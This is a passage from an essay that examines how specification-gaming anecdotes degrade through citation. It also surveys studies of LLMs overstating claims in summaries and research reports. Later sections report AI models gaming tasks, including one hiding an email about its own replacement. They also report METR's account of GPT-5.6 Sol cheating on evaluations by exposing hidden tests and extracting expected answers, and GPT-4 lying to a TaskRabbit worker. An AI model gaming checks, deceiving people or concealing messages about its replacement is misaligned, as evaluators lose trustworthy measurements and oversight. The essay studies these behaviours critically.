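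One serious error was citing work that didn't mention Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, to support a claim that people with the syndrome have intact immediate memory. The row for the organisms that played dead seems to make the same mistake, citing a real paper about something else. A minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Baethge and Jergas count secondary quotations as errors and put them at 5.3% of all quotations. A secondary quotation cites a document that got the claim from somewhere else. For example, the row on the vibrating soccer robot cites Ng's team for something Andre and Teller saw. Such a reference can be accurate even though the people it cites didn't see the event.

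Ten years earlier, the same researchers had estimated in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) that 25.4% of quotations were wrong. The 2025 figure is much lower because the counting method changed, not because medical authors became more careful. Many of the studies behind the 2015 estimate had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but each reference supports about 1.56 claims on average. The new method divides by the number of claims. If an article's 100 references support 156 claims and 25 of those claims are wrong, the error rate is 25% by the old method and 16% by the new one. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to their old set of studies, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

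A rate of 16.9% would mean about ten faulty rows among the 62 in the copy of the master list. This is only a guess, because medical authors choose their own references, while Krakovna inherited many of hers. Also, when a row cites a forum comment that is itself the story, the source almost certainly contains it.

### From a hypothesis to a fact

A wrong reference can also make people more confident in a claim. William Stewart, the US Surgeon General in the late 1960s, never promoted the idea that medicine had conquered infectious disease, but he is famous for supposedly announcing it. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces the remark to people who described his speeches second-hand, more than twenty years later, without a transcript. Somebody then published it with an incorrect citation, and later authors relied on that citation.

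The remark was easy to believe because many eminent doctors did hold that view. As with the tank legend, people attached a sound general point to an event they couldn't document. The citation did extra harm because it made it look as if somebody had found the speech.

In 2009 Steven Greenberg studied this process by mapping which papers cited which in support of a single belief. He found that authors neglected papers that weakened the belief, that papers with no relevant data spread it further, and that hypotheses became facts "through citation alone". *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, quotes his conclusion.

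The review also describes a map of this kind for the surgery, covering 51 follow-up studies and the papers they cited, 72 documents in all. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article by Åberg and colleagues that questioned whether it worked got only two citations. This doesn't prove bias, since researchers may also ignore a paper because it is old or weak. But a surgeon who read only the follow-up studies would have had little chance of learning that anyone doubted the operation's effectiveness.

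The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to claims about food and water, with networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. The researchers followed each citation back until they reached a document that cited nothing further. They then counted the paths whose final document either made the claim without a citation or didn't make it at all.

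The master list contains dead ends of both kinds. The playing-dead row leads to a paper that apparently doesn't include the incident. The rows on the carbon atoms and the tic-tac-toe program lead to a paper that cites no earlier record, but its co-authors include Punch and Miikkulainen, who were involved. Mapping AI anecdotes this way would therefore require counting witnesses separately, to avoid treating Punch's account like an unsupported statistic.

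### Corrections that don't travel

Retraction is one of the most visible corrections in science, because the journal marks the paper as unreliable and databases usually label it. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) studied citations of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

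Retraction has more effect on how notorious papers are cited. Hsiao and Schneider list an earlier study of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. The share of citations that mentioned the retraction rose from 38.2% in 2005–2010 to 71.7% in 2011–2018. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) also reports that highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction than little-known ones did.

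For AI anecdotes, this suggests that a debunking of the famous tank story has a better chance than Mark's forum post about the misdirected pointer.

The 5.4% figure doesn't transfer directly to AI anecdotes. Some authors cite a retracted paper for a harmless background point, so not every citation that omits the retraction spreads an error. Informal corrections are also harder to find than retractions. But Krakovna can change a row for all its future readers, which a journal can't do for the articles that cited a retracted paper.

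Corrections can also be missing from the text used to train language models. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of research papers for training these models, contains about 12,229 retracted papers. The researchers checked a sample of 145 and found that for 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

### Machine summaries

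People now often get summaries from language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary's claim as broader than the original if the summary dropped a limit on whom the claim applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

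Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. When the researchers told LLaMA 3.3 70B to summarize the same abstracts without introducing inaccuracies, 93 of its summaries contained such a claim. Across the models, that instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with a plain request for a summary. Summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts.

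Some of these changes are mild. In one summary, surgery "is associated" with less cancer, where the abstract has "was associated". That verb alone would mislead few doctors, so the totals overstate the harm. But a change of tense can also make one event sound like a habit, as in the master list, where GenProg "learns to delete" the answer files.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in certainty rather than breadth. They had five models, most of them newer, rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrased scientific sentences were more or less certain than the originals. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one medical example, a model presented a lung disease as the explanation for an X-ray, though the original sentence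 gave it only as a possible explanation.

Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse. A version of Claude 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so even a short chain could cause much of it. Belem and colleagues used another language model as the judge. It matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, but the humans agreed with each other only weakly, so the percentages are approximate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that errors also build up when models repeatedly translate a text, often faster with more languages or models in the chain.

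The two studies reached conflicting results on whether making a model's output less random helps. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the least random setting, which cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word made certainty less faithful. Both could be right, because they looked for different faults in mostly different models, but a user can't rely on the setting to fix both faults.

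Similar patterns appear in AI research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts reporting tests of AI models generalize from the particular model to AI as a whole. Replacing "digital organisms" with "AI" in Ofria's story is the same kind of generalization. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived. Greater use of the models for writing could explain this decline, but the data don't establish the cause.

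The newest work, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested systems that search the web and write long reports with references. It scored the reports' main conclusions against everything the reports cited. A language model did the scoring here too. On one set of research questions, it rated 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions, 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's as materially stronger than the evidence. A person who rescored a sample agreed with 62% of the scoring model's adverse verdicts, so the true rates may be lower.

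GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, both relied on search results. The researchers then gave the two systems the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| What the system got | Overstated conclusions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Overstated conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
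| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The master list gives readers roughly what these systems started with, a short text and a link. None of these studies measured how often people open links in a spreadsheet.

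## What the cases share and where they differ

A reader who opens a link in the master list may not find the story there. The table follows fourteen rows of the April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, from the digital organisms to the game superweapons.

| Story | First known account | Link in the list | Is the behaviour there? | Lost or added in the row | Published correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
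| Playing dead | Zimmer, 2005 | *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* | Apparently not | Lost the research question and the final fix | None |
| Ignored food | 2018 collection | Ellefsen and colleagues | No | Added images and mushrooms to classify | None |
| Aircraft brake | 2018 collection | Feldt, 1998 | No | Lost "sometimes"; brake became landing program | None |
| Deleted answer files | Weimer, 2013, or 2018 collection | Weimer, 2013 | Unclear | Accident became "learns to" | None |
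| Empty list | Weimer, 2013, or 2018 collection | Weimer, 2013 | Unclear | Lost the later repairs | None |
| Carbon atoms | 2018 collection | 2018 collection | Yes | Lost the second failure and Punch's name | None |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2018 collection | 2018 collection | Yes | Lost the infinite board; added "invalid" | None |
| Soccer robot | Ng and colleagues, 1999 | The same paper | Probably, second-hand | Lost Andre's and Teller's names | None |
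| Throw-in goal | Conference talk, 2020 | Paper from 2019 | Unclear | Lost the learning method | None |
| Circling bicycle | Probably Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998 | The same paper | Unclear | Added "around the goal" | None |
| Backwards Roomba | Tweet, 2018 | The tweet | Yes | Little | None |
| Disk timing | Forum comment, 2013 | The comment | Almost certainly | Lost who ran the experiment | None |
| Reappearing key | OpenAI, 2018 | OpenAI's blog post | Not in its main text in 2026 | Added a doubt | Yes, by the experimenters |
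| Superweapons | Press reports, 2016 | Kotaku UK | Yes, with the wrong cause | Kept the AI as the maker | Yes, by the programmer |

Six of the links lead, or very probably lead, to the story. Three lead to papers that seem to leave it out, and the other five are uncertain. The links that work best are the least scholarly: a tweet, a forum comment and a collection of anecdotes. Smingleigh's tweet was only about the Roomba, whereas Feldt was writing about voting systems and had no reason to mention a fault he had already fixed.

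The rows lost more than they gained, and they usually lost the ending, a name or a limiting word. Most of the changes make the program look cleverer or the researcher more helpless. The carbon row is an exception because it leaves out the second failure, so the physicists' patch appears to have worked. Only two of the stories have a published correction, both from people who had worked on the system. The lack of a correction doesn't show that the other twelve rows are accurate, because for most of them hardly anyone outside the original team could publish one.

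### How typical are these rows?

These fourteen cases are not a random sample, and odd-looking stories get checked more often. The full list of 62 looks better than these fourteen do. Here is where the "original source" links lead.

| Destination of the link | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 38 | Flipped Lego block |
| Post by a researcher or laboratory | 10 | Boat that circled to hit the same targets |
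| News or magazine article | 3 | Superweapons |
| Developer's post or bug report | 3 | Arm that moved the table |
| Video | 3 | Creature that escaped through the ceiling |
| Tweet or forum comment | 2 | Backwards Roomba |
| 2018 collection alone | 2 | Carbon atoms |
| Slides from a talk | 1 | Go program that passed for ever |

The throw-in goal is counted among the papers because its link leads to one, although the story came from a talk. Three of the ten entries counted as posts give a paper's title but link to a blog post. The Roomba story is the only one that depends on a pseudonymous teller and has no video. Code Bullet, who also uses a pseudonym, posted a video of the creature that slid along the ground with its legs hooked together.

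Fourteen of the 62 rows credit or cite the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Three more, two on exploits in the Atari game Q\*bert and one on Thompson's circuit, contain stories that are also in the collection but credit other people. In total, 17 rows (27%) share a story with the collection.

All twelve rows that credit the collection link to papers. In at least ten of them, somebody who worked on the experiment also co-wrote the collection. In those rows, the "credit" column cites a firsthand account and the "original source" column cites a paper that may not mention the event, so the two columns are arguably reversed.

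The fourteen stories in the first table also rarely come with a video or image. Only the reappearing key links to one, compared with 27 of the other 48 rows. A recording lets viewers see what happened, though the explanation given with it can still be wrong, as OpenAI's first caption for the key was.

Eleven rows quote at least a full sentence from the people who ran the system, and the quotations seem to preserve the caveats. In the row about a hide-and-seek game, players ran off with a box "in rare cases". In another, a program playing inside a learned copy of a shooting game stopped the monsters from firing "in some rollouts", meaning some of its attempts. The row about the creatures that Krcah bred for jumping is a paraphrase, and it loses a caveat. Lehman and colleagues write that "some evolved individuals" got high scores by flipping over on a long pole, but the row has only "the creatures".

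### Sixty stories from an unknown number of runs

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "these behaviours are common" and, in the same sentence, that they had collected around 60 examples. They may be right, but 60 examples can't establish that the behaviour is common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers run 100,000 experiments. If one in a thousand produces specification gaming, there are 100 incidents to choose from, and if one in five does, there are 20,000. Someone can collect sixty striking stories in either case, and the two lists could look the same.

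To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to count the runs in which nothing odd happened, and neither collection includes that count. The organizers of the 2018 collection asked for surprising events and kept the ones they liked best, and Krakovna asked for examples of gaming. People therefore didn't submit ordinary results, such as a robot learning to walk as intended.

The lists also leave out dull cases of gaming and cases that nobody noticed, so the true number could be far higher than they suggest. The length of the master list depends partly on publicity. A note in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions several new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". These submissions came because more people had heard of the list, and they don't show that programs were gaming more often.

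Lehman and colleagues also infer frequency from stories when they write that the anecdotes show "how common and widespread such surprising results are". They later suggest a better method, a survey of how often researchers in the field are surprised. The survey would be worth doing, but it would measure surprise rather than gaming. They remark that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolution. A veteran who expects loopholes might report few surprises in a year when her programs found many loopholes.

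### What fifty examples can do

Krakovna's main argument is that closing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale, and it doesn't depend on how often systems exploit them. She points out that any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but that fifty seem much less obvious.

The argument convincingly shows that people fail to foresee loopholes, since fifty teams, many of them expert, each set a task and missed something. It is less convincing about whether closing a loophole solves the problem, because most rows describe only the first loophole and not what happened after somebody closed it. The longer accounts have better evidence, but it is mixed. Punch's physicists closed one loophole and found another. Krcah first scored his creatures on the height of their centre of gravity and sometimes got motionless towers. When he scored the height of the lowest block instead, he got the flipping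 pole. But shuffling the food was enough for Ellefsen's team, and Sims let his creatures settle before he began to measure, which stopped them from gaining speed by falling.

Krakovna and colleagues worry mainly about future tasks that are too complex for a designer to consider every detail. Small experiments with one or two loopholes can't settle whether patching will work on such tasks.

Other readers need only one example from the list, but it has to be true. The early user who valued the list in conversation wanted examples that had really happened. Another commenter, under Krakovna's announcement of the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, called such examples a "proof of concept". If a row has a link, these readers can check the source, but they don't know the event happened unless they, or someone they trust, have checked.

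Krakovna also used the examples to distinguish two kinds of fault. In the boat race, the designers had chosen the wrong score, while in Q\*bert the program found a bug in the game's scoring. One well-documented case of each is enough to make the distinction clear, and adding doubtful cases wouldn't make it clearer.

### The lesson from the chimpanzees

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on anecdotes. They work at or with the UK's AI Security Institute. They compare research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

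A chimpanzee named Washoe once saw a swan and signed "water bird". People took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often such a pair would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and his analysis led to the collapse of research on ape language.

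Summerfield and colleagues see the same pattern in a famous story in which GPT-4 lied to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The master list also tends to leave out the researcher's part in events.

Their objection applies only partly to specification gaming, because a claim about gaming needs only the score and the outcome, while a claim about scheming requires someone to infer hidden aims. For example, sixty carbon atoms at one point are not a buckyball, regardless of what the algorithm was "trying" to do.

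The objection about chance does apply here. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would show cheating. One GenProg candidate deleted the answer files, which could also have been an accident. But the incident does establish that the scoring function was flawed, because broken programs got perfect scores. A single verified story is therefore good evidence about the scoring rule, but we can learn little from it about how readily an optimizer will exploit that rule.

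Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems game their objectives. They write that there is "a large literature" on it and cite the 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues, which draws its examples from the master list. This is consistent with their criticism, since many of those examples come from papers and the critics object only to basing strong claims on anecdotes *alone*. But it shows how a collection of stories can come to be cited as support for a general fact.

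### Would the argument survive without the weak rows?

A defender of the list can reply that the general claim doesn't depend on any one story. If we remove all fourteen rows in the first table and the seven others that draw on the 2018 collection, 41 rows remain, which is more than the 30 Krakovna started with. Removing that many is much too harsh, since most of those stories are probably true. Of the 41 remaining rows, 23 link to a video or picture.

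This reply holds against scattered errors, but not against a fault that most rows share, such as a missing ending. Even many sound rows can't establish a rate, because that requires running the same task many times and counting the outcomes.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did this with language models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, and they also say there has been "little systematic research" on the subject. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. An automatic check tested only the answer's format, so a model could pass by making up an answer.

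Some settings included a control. In one, a model acting as an email assistant saw a message recommending that the user replace the email assistant. In the control version, the message recommended replacing a different assistant, for the chat program Slack. The researchers measured gaming by how much more often the model hid the first message than the second, so a model that ignored a lot of email would not be counted as gaming for that alone.

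Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the later version gamed the task 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one. Some of that rise may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The rates also come from tasks designed to contain a loophole, so they don't measure how often a user will encounter one.

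### Eleven hours or 270

In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reported that cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made one of its main measurements unreliable. That measurement, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

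METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

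| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The way a tester counts cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops the cheating attempts (three out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. So 20 hours is beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it. Dropping attempts also leaves less data, and METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

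METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Repeating "over 270 hours" without the scoring rule omits a qualification, just as the master list did when it dropped "sometimes" from the story of the aircraft brake.

METR's post is much better evidence than a tweet. METR defined cheating, compared the model with others and showed what difference the cheating made. But outsiders still have to trust METR to some extent, because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential details and didn't change any conclusions, though it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

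The result strongly supports the claim that optimizers exploit loopholes in the tests people set them. But it doesn't make the Roomba story more certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol has very little in common with a hobbyist's vacuum cleaner.

### A better row

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report, with any anecdote, how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. The master list has no field for either. The example below uses Ofria's organisms to show what a row could contain.

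| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the designer wanted | Constant replication rates, so that he could study robustness to mutation |
| What the system selected | Mutants that replicated no faster than their parents in a separate test |
| What happened, in the source's words | "The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and halt their replication" |
| Witness | Charles Ofria, who ran the experiment |
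| Kind of evidence | First-hand account |
| Earliest account | Zimmer, 2005 |
| Where to find the story | Lehman and colleagues, under "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test" |
| Setting | Simulation |
| How often it happened | Not reported |
| What happened next | Random inputs helped; tracking lineages solved the problem |
| Corrections | None known |
| Last checked | Name and date |

"Not reported" is more useful than a blank, which could also mean that nobody looked. Recording the place in the source matters too, because a checker who has to name a heading, page or video timestamp will notice if the story isn't there. This requirement alone would probably have caught the wrong links for Ofria's organisms, the food networks and the brake.

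At half an hour a row, filling in the extra fields for 62 rows would take 31 hours, about three times what Krakovna said she had spent on the whole project when she looked back on it. She could start with the stories people repeat most and mark the rest as unchecked. For new examples, she could add the fields to the submission form, since the person filling it in will often already have the source open.
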